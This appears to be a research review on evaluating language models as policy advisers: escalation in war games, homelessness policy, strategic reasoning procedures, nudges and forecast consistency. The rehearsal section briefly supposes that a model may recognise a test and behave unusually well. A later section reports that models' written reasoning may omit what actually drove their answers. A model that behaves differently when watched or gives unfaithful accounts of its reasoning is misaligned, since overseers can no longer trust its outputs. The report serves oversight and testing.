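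The roles also complicate the comparison of the models' "personalities". One of the two leaders had a risk-tolerant style, and the instructions described that leader as unpredictable, so Gemini was partly repeating its instructions when it wrote that its unpredictable reputation was a useful tool. The instructions can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.2 never described unpredictability as a strategy, and Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time, compared with over 70% for the other two models. Still, an office that asks a model to play a bold foreign leader and gets bold moves learns little about how the model would advise the office's own minister.

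### Interventions that reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter object that the earlier studies tested models the way a careless user would use them. The studies by Rivera and colleagues and by Jensen and colleagues held the temperature setting fixed instead of testing its effect. Elbaum and Panter think these studies also lacked the careful instructions and added context that a competent user would provide. They consider calls to restrict the use of models in national security premature and expect governments to use models anyway.

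To test this, they reran the eight-nation game from its neutral start with a small open model, Mistral-7B. They tried lower temperatures and three additions to the prompt, each roughly 50 words or fewer in a prompt of about 1,800 words. One addition summarised research on escalation, one asked the model to write down how it would balance its objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions, and one asked it to write down strategies for de-escalation. They ran each version ten times.

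| Version | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Reflection on objectives and risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Reflection on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

With the de-escalation prompt, violent actions fell by more than 80% and there were no nuclear actions, compared with about six over the original version's ten runs. Conflict still grew during the game in every version, but the average score on the last day was 6.5 with the de-escalation prompt and 6.7 at the lowest temperature, compared with 11.1 in the original.

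These are large effects for such simple changes. The de-escalation prompt also worked much better than the research summary, which suggests that telling a model what to think about can matter more than giving it background. Models in the original game were already asked to reason privately before each move, so the gain probably came from what they were told to reason about, not merely from reasoning.

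The temperature result is less likely to carry over to other models. Lowering the temperature makes likely choices more likely. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model picks its action as a single word, and that at temperature 1 the probability of talks is 80% and of an attack 20%. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities are squared and rescaled, so the attack falls to 0.04 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04), or about 6%. If the attack starts at 60%, it rises to 69%. Lowering the temperature therefore makes escalation less likely when it is an unlikely choice, but more likely when it is already the model's most likely choice. Jensen and colleagues ran their open models at temperature 0 in the 2025 benchmark, and Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B still often recommended force.

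Elbaum and Panter regard Mistral-7B as a hard test because its developers gave it little training against harmful outputs. That is reasonable for testing the prompts, but the model may be an easy case for testing temperature, since a small model with erratic replies has more randomness to remove.

The study also didn't measure whether the nations achieved their objectives, as Elbaum and Panter acknowledge, so a government that gave way on everything would get an excellent score. In Payne's games without deadlines, opponents learned that they could safely escalate against GPT-5.2 because it reliably showed restraint. An instruction to de-escalate might have the same effect, so a tester should measure what the government loses as well as how far the crisis escalates.

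Elbaum and Panter are right that a bare model's escalation rate is a poor guide to how a model will behave once staff have set it up with care. Rivera and colleagues had also warned that their prompts probably affected the results. But ten runs per version, with one model and one starting point, can't show that restrictions are unnecessary. If fewer than 50 words can halve the score, the wording is part of the safeguard, and someone needs to control changes to it, because a later edit to the standing instructions could undo the gain without anyone noticing.

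### Civil policy

Like the diplomat, a homelessness charity deciding how to spend its budget has several defensible options. *What Would an LLM Do?* (Le Coz, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents 170 scenarios about homelessness, each with four possible policies. Most are set in Barcelona, Johannesburg, South Bend in Indiana, or Macau. GPT-4.1 drafted nearly all the scenarios from a hand-written example, and researchers and local experts reviewed them. Experts in three of the cities then ranked the policies in ten local scenarios and ten with no particular location.

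GPT-4.1 agreed with the Johannesburg expert's first choice in 50% of the local scenarios and with the South Bend expert's in 60%. Choosing at random among the four options would produce 25% agreement. In the scenarios without a location, GPT-4.1 agreed with the two experts 20% and 60% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 40% of the time. Each agreement rate is based on ten scenarios, so a 20-point difference represents two answers.

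Because the experts disagreed with one another, a low score doesn't necessarily indicate a fault. The direction of the differences is more useful. GPT-4.1 tended to prefer policies that protect people from immediate physical harm, whereas the experts more often chose skills training, participation or community ties. For people living in cars in South Bend, the model favoured a supervised car park and the expert favoured grants to convert buildings into housing. One exception was a Johannesburg scenario about an open drug market, in which the expert chose a surge in policing, while GPT-4.1 ranked that last and chose a supervised consumption site.

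The wording of the request affected the results here too. When Le Coz and colleagues told four other models to consider the local context, the models' first choices moved closer to the Johannesburg expert's, even in scenarios that already described the city.

The researchers also took three Barcelona scenarios in which GPT-4.1 and the expert had made different first choices, and simulated the effects of both policies on 80 artificial people over two months. GPT-4.1's choices did somewhat better overall. In the first scenario, for example, its choice raised the score for belonging by 0.021, while the expert's lowered it by 0.036. This is weak evidence for GPT-4.1's judgement. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, translated each policy into changes in people's behaviour, so the results depend on that model's assumptions about what the policies do. Two months is also a short time to judge housing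 or training, and it favours the immediate protection that GPT-4.1 tended to choose.

Invented scenarios can also make a model look more dependable than it would be with real cases. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) had models prioritise people who needed homelessness services, using real records kept on local machines. The models' priorities varied between runs, between models, and from the official vulnerability scoring systems. In the ranking task, the models' rankings had negligible or even negative correlations with the official scores, and predicted actual allocations less well than those scores did. The models did broadly agree with members of the public when comparing two cases at a time. A manager who checked a few pairs might therefore find the model sensible and miss how badly it ordered a full waiting list.

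### What a rehearsal can show

Rehearsals are good at showing what a model's advice depends on. In the studies above, the advice changed with the country, the options, the framing and the instructions, and probably with deadlines. This is useful to know even when there is no agreed right answer, because officials can usually agree that some details shouldn't matter. For example, reordering the options shouldn't change the advice from seizing the dam to seeking arbitration.

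A rehearsal can't show how often a model would make errors in government use. If a model chooses a nuclear option in 23% of replies, that percentage depends on the scenarios tested. Two experts wrote these scenarios, and many are far more dangerous than an ordinary week in a foreign ministry. Without an agreed right answer, nobody can say how many of those replies were errors. Jensen and colleagues didn't collect human answers to the nuclear scenarios, so their results can't show whether officials would have been more restrained.

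A model may also treat a simulation as a game. Rivera and colleagues told their models that actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation. However, a world of nations named after colours, with a list of 27 moves, still looks like a game, as do Payne's contests, which produced a winner every time. A model that has read many war stories and game reports may continue in that style, and a model that recognises a test may behave unusually well. Both possibilities are hard to rule out. One partial check is to present the same crisis as a game and as an ordinary briefing with attachments, in the format that staff use. If the advice differs, the briefing version is the better guide.

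Jensen and colleagues point out that a model with particular instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the bare version tested in a benchmark. Published results can help an office decide what to look for in its own rehearsal, but they can't replace it.

### A short protocol

1. Before any runs, officials write about ten cases from their own area of work. They list the actions that the model must never take or recommend in each, and the details that should not change its advice. At least one case should be one where they agree that giving way is right.

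2. The tester makes several versions of each case, each with one change from the original. The changes worth trying first are the name of the country or group, a deadline, a sentence about survival being at stake, an added moderate option, and a "none of the above" option with room for an explanation. The order of the options should be random throughout. In the nuclear benchmark, Llama 4 Maverick chose the second-listed option in 65% of its arms-control replies.

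3. The tester runs each version about 60 times with the standing instructions that staff will use. Five runs are too few to rule out a rare disaster. A model that picks a forbidden action 45% of the time would still get through five runs without one about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). With 60 clean runs, the same reasoning rules out rates above about 5%, though only for that version of that case. Ten cases in six versions come to 3,600 replies, which is a small number beside the 380,000 in the nuclear benchmark.

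4. Long games are too expensive for 60 runs of everything. The tester can play a few, find the moment just before the worst move, and put that moment to the model 60 times as a single question.

5. If the model will act without approval, one forbidden action in any run should stop deployment. If it will only advise, a forbidden recommendation should stop its use for that kind of case until the office has found the cause and repeated the runs. So should a shift of more than 20 percentage points between peaceful and forceful advice after a change that officials had called irrelevant. With 60 runs per version, smaller shifts could be chance. A model that never gives way in the case where officials agreed that it should is unfit to advise on bargaining, however calm its other answers are.

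## Making the model reason in explicit steps

In the Sobotka study's main experiments, the models had to reply with only an action. An obvious remedy for some of their mistakes is to make a model work through the problem before it answers, and Sobotka and colleagues recommend "enforcing explicit reasoning steps". But that phrase could mean at least four different measures, and evidence for one doesn't necessarily apply to the others.

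### Four measures

Suppose the neighbour kept the river agreement in four of the last ten dry summers, and the government knows nothing else about its intentions. A 40% chance that the neighbour will keep the agreement is then a reasonable estimate. At that probability, relying on the agreement is worth 3.6 and hedging is worth 4.2, so the government should hedge. An office could try to get the model to that answer in four ways.

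1. It can ask for written reasoning. The prompt tells an ordinary model to work through the evidence before it recommends anything. The model might count the summers, write down 40%, compare 3.6 with 4.2 and recommend hedging. It might also write a thoughtful paragraph about trust between neighbours and never compare the payoffs.

2. It can use a reasoning model. The prompt stays the same, but the model's training leads it to write out steps, and many vendors let the user set how much of this it does.

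3. It can write the belief into the prompt. The prompt states that the neighbour has a 40% chance of keeping the agreement and asks for a choice. The figure may come from the model's own earlier answer, from an analyst or from a probe. The model no longer has to estimate anything, but it still has to choose.

4. It can use a fixed procedure. The model supplies the 40%, and a spreadsheet works out 3.6 and 4.2 and picks hedging. In looser versions, software calculates a starting point and the model may depart from it.

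Only the strict version of the fourth measure guarantees that the choice follows from the model's belief, and even that version doesn't correct a wrong belief. If the evidence supports a probability of 70% but the model estimates 40%, the spreadsheet selects hedging. At 70%, hedging has an expected value of 3.6, compared with 4.8 for relying.

### Asking for written reasoning

Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025) tried the first measure on an older open model, Llama-2-70B, in *Game of Thoughts*. In Colonel Blotto, one of their five games, two players divide troops among battlefields. The player with more troops on a battlefield takes it, and the player who takes more battlefields wins. When the researchers asked only for a move, the model favoured 13 ways of dividing its troops, and 12 of them were easy to beat. Its two favourites left two battlefields empty, so they could at best draw.

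The researchers then told the model to explain what the opponent was likely to do before choosing its own move. Its moves improved somewhat but were still not consistently strong. Asking it to respond to its own first suggestion did not significantly improve them further.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, examined what goes wrong in this kind of free-form reasoning using Leduc Hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck. More than 47% of the model's planning steps were unsupported because it reversed its own assumptions, for example assuming one thing at step 2 and the opposite at step 3. Its estimates of how likely an opponent was to make a move in the same situation ranged from 10% to 90%. In the river case, a model might write that the neighbour is desperate for water, and two sentences later that the neighbour values its reputation. Each sentence is sensible, and the model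 could go on to recommend either option.

Generating more text didn't reliably improve results either. Chen and colleagues compared several ways of running a model in Liar's Dice, a bluffing game about hidden dice. The plain model used about 3,300 tokens a game and averaged 0.217 points. ReTA, a method that makes the model think several moves ahead, used about 109,000 tokens and averaged 0.286 points. Another method used about 48,000 tokens and averaged 0.472 points.

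The subject of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length. In Elbaum and Panter's crisis games, asking the model to reflect on de-escalation reduced the escalation score twice as much as asking it to reflect on objectives and risk. An office that wants the model to compare payoffs should therefore ask it to state the probability, then the value of each option at that probability, and then its choice.

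### Using a reasoning model

Sobotka and colleagues come closest to testing written reasoning in their appendix on commercial models. The two reasoning models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed less letter bias and a slower decline in updating. In one of the harder tasks, the opponent behaved differently in red and blue rounds. GPT-5.4 mini, like the open models, identified the opponent's type less accurately in this task than in the simpler one-step task, while the reasoning models identified it more accurately. The researchers suggest that the second pair of strategies gives a model more chances to tell the types apart, if it can do the extra work.

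The paper's sample prompts show how large this advantage can be. In the one-step example, the two types play A with probabilities 0.28 and 0.63, so one A favours the second type by 2.25 to 1. In the two-colour example, they play A in red rounds with probabilities 0.82 and 0.05, so one A in a red round favours the first type by more than 16 to 1. A model can use that evidence only if it keeps the two colours apart, which written notes help it do.

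This is encouraging, but the three models differ in size and training as well as in whether they wrote out their reasoning, and the researchers didn't switch reasoning on and off within one model. They also report the payoff comparison only for GPT-5.4 mini. They recommend written reasoning, and their results offer some indirect support for it, but the results don't show that it raises payoffs.

Yamin and colleagues' medical study is a cleaner comparison because it varied the amount of reasoning within one model, GPT-5. The study found that more reasoning made the model more consistent, but a model can be consistent even when its estimate is wrong.

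### Writing the belief into the prompt

Sobotka and colleagues tested the third measure directly. They used a probe to read the model's internal belief, stated that belief in words in the prompt and asked the model for an action. They compared the resulting play with the model's ordinary play in 2,000 matrix games, 2,000 hands of poker and 300 games of The Chameleon.

The written belief strongly affected what the models did. It also reduced the letter bias in the matrix games, making the model more likely to choose the best response when it was labeled B. But including the belief in the prompt sometimes raised the models' payoffs and sometimes lowered them.

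The quality of the beliefs can't explain this in the matrix games, since a player who always chose the best response to them would have earned close to the maximum. The models must have misused the information. The researchers don't establish how, but the river game shows one possibility. Suppose relying on a broken agreement pays 0 instead of 2. Relying is then the better choice only if the neighbour has more than a 62.5% chance of keeping the agreement. A model told that the chance is 55% might switch to relying on the agreement because the neighbour will probably keep it, without comparing the payoffs. Relying would earn 3.3 on average, while hedging would earn 3.9.

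Sobotka and colleagues also suggest adding internal beliefs to the prompt as a safeguard, but their own experiment gives little reason to expect that this alone would improve decisions. It may still help with label bias, though an office can also tackle that by randomising the labels and repeating the question.

Most offices can't probe a model, so they would have to put the model's stated belief or an analyst's estimate in the prompt. The study tested neither. A written belief strongly affects the choice, so the source of the figure matters a great deal. An estimate copied into the prompt from a document that the neighbour helped to write could do more harm than the same document would in a thick file.

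### Simulating play and revising the choice

The simplest fixed procedure is a spreadsheet that calculates the best response. Sobotka and colleagues in effect tested this by comparing the models' play with the best response to the models' own beliefs. The open models would have earned more by playing that response. But the spreadsheet requires a belief about the opponent as an input. Kempinski and colleagues instead let the model build up an idea of the opponent by playing against itself.

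Applying this to the river game requires payoffs for the neighbour too. Suppose keeping the agreement is always worth 3 to the neighbour. Breaking it is worth 5 if the government has relied on it, because a government short of water has to make concessions, and 1 if the government has hedged. The procedure then goes as follows.

1. Software asks the model many times what it would do. The frequencies of its answers form a starting strategy, such as relying 80% of the time.
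2. The software draws a move from that strategy, tells the model that the other side will probably play it, and asks for a reply. It repeats this to collect a set of candidate replies.
3. It calculates how much each candidate earns on average against a sample of earlier moves, and records the winner. It does this many times.
4. The share of these rounds that a candidate wins becomes its probability in the next strategy. The software then returns to step 2.

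In Kempinski's games, both players have the same options, so the model can reply to its own earlier strategy. In the river game, it would have to alternate between playing the government and playing the neighbour.

The researchers tried three versions. The first replies only to the latest strategy, and in the river game it would cycle. If the government relies on the agreement, the neighbour should break it, so the government should hedge. The neighbour should then keep the agreement, and the government should rely on it again. The second version replies to an even mixture of all earlier strategies, which dampens these swings. The third keeps a growing list of moves, calculates an equilibrium among them, asks the model for replies to that equilibrium and adds the most common reply to the list. It skips the scoring in steps 3 and 4.

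The table shows how exploitable each version's strategies were in the three harder games. In Colonel Blotto, a score of 1 means an opponent who knew the strategy could win every time.

| Game | Replies to the latest strategy | Replies to all earlier strategies | Equilibrium among listed moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 1 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Tennis coach | 1 | 0.09 | 0.6 |
| All-pay auction | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.059 |

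The first version did go in circles in Colonel Blotto and in the tennis game, where coaches choose the order in which their players compete. It sometimes had the highest payoff of the three, but an office would have to know when to stop it. The second version did well in both of those games but failed to settle in the auction, where every bidder pays and only the highest wins. The third was hard to exploit in the auction but earned no more there than the plain model. All three versions beat the plain model in the prisoner's dilemma, one of the two easier games, and tied with it in the other.

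Kempinski and colleagues also prove that an idealised form of the third version eventually reaches an equilibrium, provided that the model has some chance of suggesting each possible move. The proof doesn't require the model to reason well, because the software will eventually add every move to its list and can then calculate the equilibrium by itself.

### Starting from an equilibrium

Before play begins, SAGE has a program play the game against itself until it reaches an approximate equilibrium strategy. SAGE then takes the model through three steps at each turn.

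First, the model receives the equilibrium strategy's recommendation for the current position. In one poker hand, this was to check with a probability of 92.4%. Chen and colleagues call this step "anchor", and here the first figure is meant to influence the model's answer. With the neighbour's payoffs above, at equilibrium in the river game, the government relies half the time and the neighbour keeps the agreement half the time.

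Second, the model receives an estimate of the opponent's style, such as "conservative" or "bluffer", and may depart from the equilibrium to exploit that style. The estimate weights the whole record at 85% and the last ten games at 15%. If the whole record suggests a 60% chance that an opponent is conservative and the last ten games suggest 20%, the estimate is 0.85 × 60% + 0.15 × 20% = 54%. In the river game, suppose the record suggests that the neighbour keeps the agreement 70% of the time. Relying on the agreement every time would then be worth 4.8, compared with 4.2 for relying on it half the time. But if the neighbour noticed and began to break the agreement every time, the government would earn only 2, compared with 3.5 if it relied on the agreement half the time.

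Third, SAGE finds similar situations from earlier games and gives the model hypotheses about what it may have overlooked in them. In one bidding game, one hypothesis was that the opponent might bid its highest card, so the model raised its bid and won the prize.

The table shows average payoffs per game against six common styles of opponent. "Program alone" means the equilibrium strategy with no language model. In Goofspiel, players bid numbered cards for prizes.

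| Game | Plain model | Program alone | SAGE | SAGE's gain over the plain model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc Hold'em | 0.778 | 0.914 | 1.139 | 46.4% |
| Liar's Dice | 0.217 | 0.367 | 0.494 | 127.6% |
| Goofspiel | 1.444 | 1.081 | 2.744 | 90.0% |

The largest percentage gain is on the smallest starting payoff and amounts to about 0.28 points per game. In two of the three games, the program without a language model also beat the plain model. An office with a problem simple enough to solve this way may therefore not need a language model to make the choice.

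SAGE also had an advantage against these opponents, because its estimates used the same kinds of playing style that the researchers had given them. It did less well in direct matches of 60 games against ten other agents. It at least broke even against eight agents in Liar's Dice, eight in Goofspiel and only five in Leduc Hold'em. Against a model that used the equilibrium strategy without the other two steps, SAGE won narrowly in Liar's Dice and lost narrowly in Goofspiel. In Leduc Hold'em, it lost to that model by almost 3 chips a game and won only 8.3% of the games. Adapting to an opponent's apparent style can worsen results when the opponent doesn't have one of the expected weaknesses.

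The gains depended heavily on the quality of the equilibrium strategy. When the researchers used a less accurate strategy in Leduc Hold'em, SAGE lost about 87% of its gain over the plain model, earning 0.825 compared with the plain model's 0.778.

### Why these procedures need known rules

To score a move, the software in both studies needs a complete list of moves and the payoff for every combination of them. It must also be able to replay the game thousands of times. Card games and auctions meet these conditions, but a water dispute rarely does. The neighbour could offer compensation, ask a third country to mediate or quietly take slightly more water than the treaty allows. The software can't find these moves through simulation because they aren't in its table of payoffs.

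The payoffs are also judgements. If they are wrong, an accurate equilibrium might do worse than a rough one calculated from the right payoffs. The drop in SAGE's results shows that little of the benefit may remain when the starting strategy is poor.

An office can use the simplest procedure even if its officials disagree about some of the values. Suppose one official thinks that relying on a broken agreement is worth 2 and another thinks it is worth 0. The first should then rely on the agreement only if the chance of compliance is above 50%, and the second only if it is above 62.5%. If the model estimates that the neighbour has a 40% chance of complying, both should hedge despite their disagreement. If it estimates 55%, only the second should hedge, so the office knows to discuss the value they disagree on.

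### Prompts against anchoring and framing

Written reasoning might also protect against irrelevant figures and loaded wording. An office might warn the model to ignore a figure, or ask it to "consider the opposite", that is, to give reasons why its first answer could be wrong. But such prompts may not work. In the study of persuasion games, for example, an instruction to use Bayesian updating didn't remove the effect of the order of evidence.

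These prompts can also appear to work when they don't. In the earlier anchoring example, the model estimated a 22% chance of compliance after the random number 10 and 42% after 60, for an index of 0.4. Suppose a request to consider the opposite changes these answers to 49% and 51%. The index falls to 0.04, but if the evidence supports 30%, both answers are now less accurate because the prompt has pushed the model towards 50%. A tester therefore needs some questions with known answers.

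A warning instead risks teaching the model to ignore every figure it didn't calculate, including relevant ones such as the compliance rate under similar treaties. The source selectivity measure described earlier can detect this, because a good warning reduces the effect of random numbers but not of reliable ones.

The evidence is better on whether reasoning models resist being steered. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) sent 3,600 agents to a simulated online grocery shop, where each chose between two products in each of six categories. The agents used six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning either switched off or set to high. A third of the agents found one product in each category already selected. Another third saw one labelled as having the highest customer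 satisfaction, and the rest saw neither. The researchers varied which product they preselected or labelled, so that real differences between the products would cancel out.

| Nudge | Chose the favoured product, reasoning off | Reasoning set to high |
|---|---|---|
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Customer satisfaction label | 96% | 98% |

Without a nudge, the figure was about 50%. On average, more reasoning made the agents slightly less likely to accept a preselected product and slightly more likely to follow the label, but the effects differed greatly between models. Reasoning reduced Gemini 3.5 Flash's acceptance of the preselected product from 84% to 48%, which is about chance. It raised GPT-5.4 mini's rate of following the label from 91% to 99%.

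Halimeh and colleagues say the wider evidence is mixed on whether stronger reasoning makes models more robust. Their own results are mixed too, but they don't show that reasoning made the agents choose worse. Customer satisfaction is a sensible reason to prefer one carton of milk to another, and the agents had no other instructions about what to look for. Accepting a preselected product also does no harm if it is as good as the alternative.

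The finding is still useful to an office, because official papers contain both kinds of cue. A draft with the box for "hedge" already ticked resembles the preselected product, and a sentence saying that most governments in the region have hedged resembles the satisfaction label. A reasoning model might give less weight to the tick and more to the sentence. How much weight the sentence deserves depends on what the other governments knew, which someone has to check. The study didn't test anchoring by irrelevant numbers, or prompts that ask a model to deliberate, so the office needs to test those separately.

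### Whether the steps produced the answer

All this assumes that the written steps reflect how the model made its choice, and they may not. Suppose a model favours option A, which is to rely on the river agreement, because it is labelled A. The model could still write a persuasive argument about the neighbour's long-term interest in cooperation, and a reviewer who read it would see no sign that the label had affected the choice.

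Sobotka and colleagues treat it as well documented that models give plausible reports with no causal connection to their internal computation. They cite a 2023 paper on models prompted to reason in steps and a 2025 paper on models trained to reason, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. The problem therefore affects both kinds of model.

Some evidence also suggests that what a model states is related to how it chooses. Sobotka and colleagues used a probe to read information from successive layers of Llama. Information about the opponent's type became much easier to read at around layer 30, and the model's next action became easier to predict between layers 35 and 40. The same internal activity also predicted the belief that the model would state, often better than it predicted the truth. The researchers take this as a sign that asking for a belief triggers processing similar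 to the kind that selects an action. This is only a correlation, and it concerns short statements of belief rather than long chains of reasoning, but it is a reason not to dismiss everything a model writes as invention.

An evaluator can test whether the written steps reflect what led to the answer by adding a cue that shouldn't matter, such as an earlier verdict with no reasons attached, and comparing the answers with and without it. Suppose the verdict changes the recommendation in 30 out of 100 cases, and the written steps mention it in 12 of those. In the other 18, a reviewer would read an explanation that leaves out what changed the answer. Since answers also vary by chance, the evaluator should repeat each case before counting a change.

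The second test is to edit the steps. The evaluator takes a chain of reasoning that arrives at 40%, changes the figure to 70%, deletes everything after it and asks the model to continue. With the original payoffs, the recommendation should change from hedging to relying. If the model still recommends hedging, the figure probably wasn't the reason for its choice. This test requires access to the model's full reasoning and the ability to continue it from edited text, which a vendor may not provide.

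### What a reviewer can infer

Written steps are more useful for finding bad advice than for confirming good advice. If a model states a 40% chance of compliance, correctly calculates 3.6 and 4.2, and then recommends relying on compliance even though its figures show that this is the worse option, a reviewer can reject the recommendation without knowing how the model works. The reviewer can do the same if a step cites an invented treaty or reverses an earlier assumption without new evidence.

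If every step is correct, the reviewer can infer that there is an argument for the recommendation and that its visible parts are coherent. That has some value, because an official can defend such an argument to a minister. But the reviewer can't infer that the model considered everything relevant. The calculation for the river agreement may be correct even if the model ignored a report that the neighbour has just finished a reservoir and no longer needs to break the agreement. The reviewer also can't infer that the model would have given different advice if the argument had supported the opposite conclusion, unless someone has tested this.

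A strict procedure gives the reviewer more to rely on. If a spreadsheet calculates the best option from a stated probability and stated payoffs, the reviewer knows exactly why the result was hedging and can concentrate on where the 40% probability came from and whether the payoffs are right.

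## Checking the model's answers against each other

Asking a model several related questions can reveal problems that a reviewer might not see in a single chain of reasoning, because the answers can contradict each other even when each has a sensible explanation. Sobotka and colleagues recommend "continual belief consistency checks" as a safeguard but don't test whether they improve decisions. Most of the evidence on such checks comes from forecasting research, where researchers can wait for the outcome and see whether consistent answers were also accurate.

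### Five checks

Suppose a foreign ministry asks a model how likely a ceasefire is to hold for six months. The table lists five ways to check the answer, from cheapest to most expensive.

| Check | What the tester asks | What consistent answers look like |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The same question in 20 new conversations | The answers stay close together |
| Rewording and reordering | The same question in other words, or with the options shuffled | The answers don't depend on the wording or order |
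| Opposite event | How likely is the ceasefire to fail? | The two probabilities add up to 100% |
| Joint and conditional events | How likely are peace talks if the ceasefire holds? How likely are both? | P(holds) × P(talks if it holds) = P(both) |
| New evidence | The first question again after each new report | Each change fits the strength of the evidence |

Repeating a question takes only computing time. For the second and third checks, someone also has to write new questions and confirm that they mean what they should. If a single shelling counts as a failure in one question but not in the other, the ceasefire could "hold" and "fail" at once, and the probabilities could correctly add up to more than 100%.

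The fourth check can reveal contradictions that a reader would easily miss. If the model gives a 60% chance that the ceasefire holds and a 50% chance of talks if it does, the chance of both should be 30%. An answer of 45% may look reasonable, but it contradicts the other two. The fifth check takes the most work because the tester has to repeat it throughout an exchange and judge how strong each report is. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, described earlier, is one way to summarise the results.

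The tester should ask each question in a separate conversation. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked the open model GPT-OSS-120B for the probabilities of 14 related events, such as a share price rising by more than a certain amount the next day. The model contradicted itself when they asked about one event at a time, as staff in different offices would, but the contradictions almost disappeared when they asked about all 14 together.

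### Turning a contradiction into a score

Suppose the model gives a 70% chance that the ceasefire holds and a 45% chance that it fails. Treat these as prices for two bets, each of which pays 1 if its event happens. Someone who sells both bets at those prices takes in 0.70 + 0.45 = 1.15. Exactly one of the events will happen, so the seller pays out 1 and keeps 0.15 either way. A set of bets that guarantees a profit like this is called a Dutch book. The guaranteed profit measures how badly the model's answers conflict, and no one has to place the bets to calculate it.

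Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used this idea to score ten kinds of check on one scale. They imagined a market in which a trader can change the price of an event. If the event then happens, the trader earns the logarithm of the new price minus the logarithm of the old one. The score is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee. For an event and its opposite, with stated probabilities a and b, it is:

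score = −2 log[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)]

For the ceasefire, the trader does best by changing 70% to about 63% and 45% to about 37%. If the ceasefire holds, the trader loses 0.108 on the first change and gains 0.133 on the second. If it fails, the trader gains 0.215 and loses 0.191. The profit is about 0.024 either way. Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a failure, so the ceasefire answers fail. Answers of 50% and 60% would score roughly 0.01.

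The logarithms give more weight to contradictions about rare events. Answers of 89% and 1% add up to ten points less than 100%, and answers of 50% and 60% to ten points more, but the first pair gets a higher score, about 0.057. This makes sense for policy, because the 89% answer implies an 11% chance of failure and the 1% answer a 1% chance, and a ministry would prepare very differently for the two.

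A single pair of answers can fail this check by chance. If repeated answers vary by about 10 percentage points, as Yamin and colleagues found in medical cases, the sum of two answers varies by about 14 points. For answers near 50%, a model whose average answers added up correctly would then fail about half the time. OpenAI's o1-mini failed on 58% of questions from forecasting websites and 52% of questions based on news articles, and some of those failures may have been due to chance. An office can largely avoid such failures by averaging about 20 answers to each question before adding the averages.

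### Consistency and accuracy

Paleka and colleagues compared these scores with accuracy for a range of models, some prompted to reason in steps. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

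Models with fewer contradictions tended to forecast better. The correlation between the combined inconsistency score and the Brier score was 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on the news questions. For the check on conditional probabilities, it was 0.92 and 0.71. The cheaper opposite-event check predicted accuracy much less well, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. On the news questions, models that did better on it were, if anything, less accurate. An office that wants to compare models before any outcomes are known should therefore use the conditional check, even though it costs more.

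Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. The correlation is also measured across models, so it doesn't show that a consistent answer to one question is more likely to be right.

Andrews and Sarkar found a similar pattern in 15 mostly recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They measured the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked, which would be 0.075 for the ceasefire answers. It ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. If the only contradiction were between an event and its opposite, the two probabilities would add up to about 100.4% for GPT-OSS-120B and 140% for Mistral Small 3.2. More consistent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But accuracy scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, so a model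 that contradicts itself far less may be only slightly more accurate. The outcomes may also have been in some models' training data, which would affect their accuracy scores.

Questions that linked two companies or several days produced more contradictions than questions about one company on one day. Policy questions often link several events, so a model that passes simple checks may still contradict itself when a ministry asks about a ceasefire, an election and a refugee agreement together.

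### Forcing the answers to agree

Correcting contradictions between a model's forecasts did not reliably make them more accurate when Paleka and colleagues tried it with GPT-4o mini. Their software generated related questions, found the trader's best prices and used those as the new forecasts. The new forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the corrections, but not reliably so on other checks.

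Training a model to forecast doesn't remove every contradiction either. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that forecasting training improved an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on Paleka's checks by 15%, but worsened its score on the opposite-event check by 46%.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) explains why correction by arithmetic is risky. In an example adapted from the paper, a model gives a 40% chance that a ceasefire lasts at least three months and a 50% chance that it lasts at least six. The second can't be more likely than the first, so at least one answer is wrong. The smallest correction sets both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both answers improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first answer was right and the correction makes it wrong.

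Yuan and colleagues instead trained a small model to read all the related forecasts and the reasoning behind them, then revise the forecasts together. The original forecasts came from GPT-5.1 with access to a news search. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to a total that differed from 100% by about 22 percentage points (root mean square), so the problem isn't confined to old models. The table compares four ways of revising the forecasts.

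| Method | Change in Brier score | Reduction in contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model reads the forecasts and reasoning | −9.3% | 83–86% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | 42–53% |
| Smallest arithmetic correction | −2.8% | 100% |
| Untrained model reconciles the forecasts | +4.0% | 100% |

The two methods that removed every contradiction did the least for accuracy, and one of them reduced it. When the researchers hid the reasoning from the trained model, its gain in accuracy fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. Working out which forecast had the better evidence was apparently the useful step, and a reviewer can also do this by reading the reasons behind both answers.

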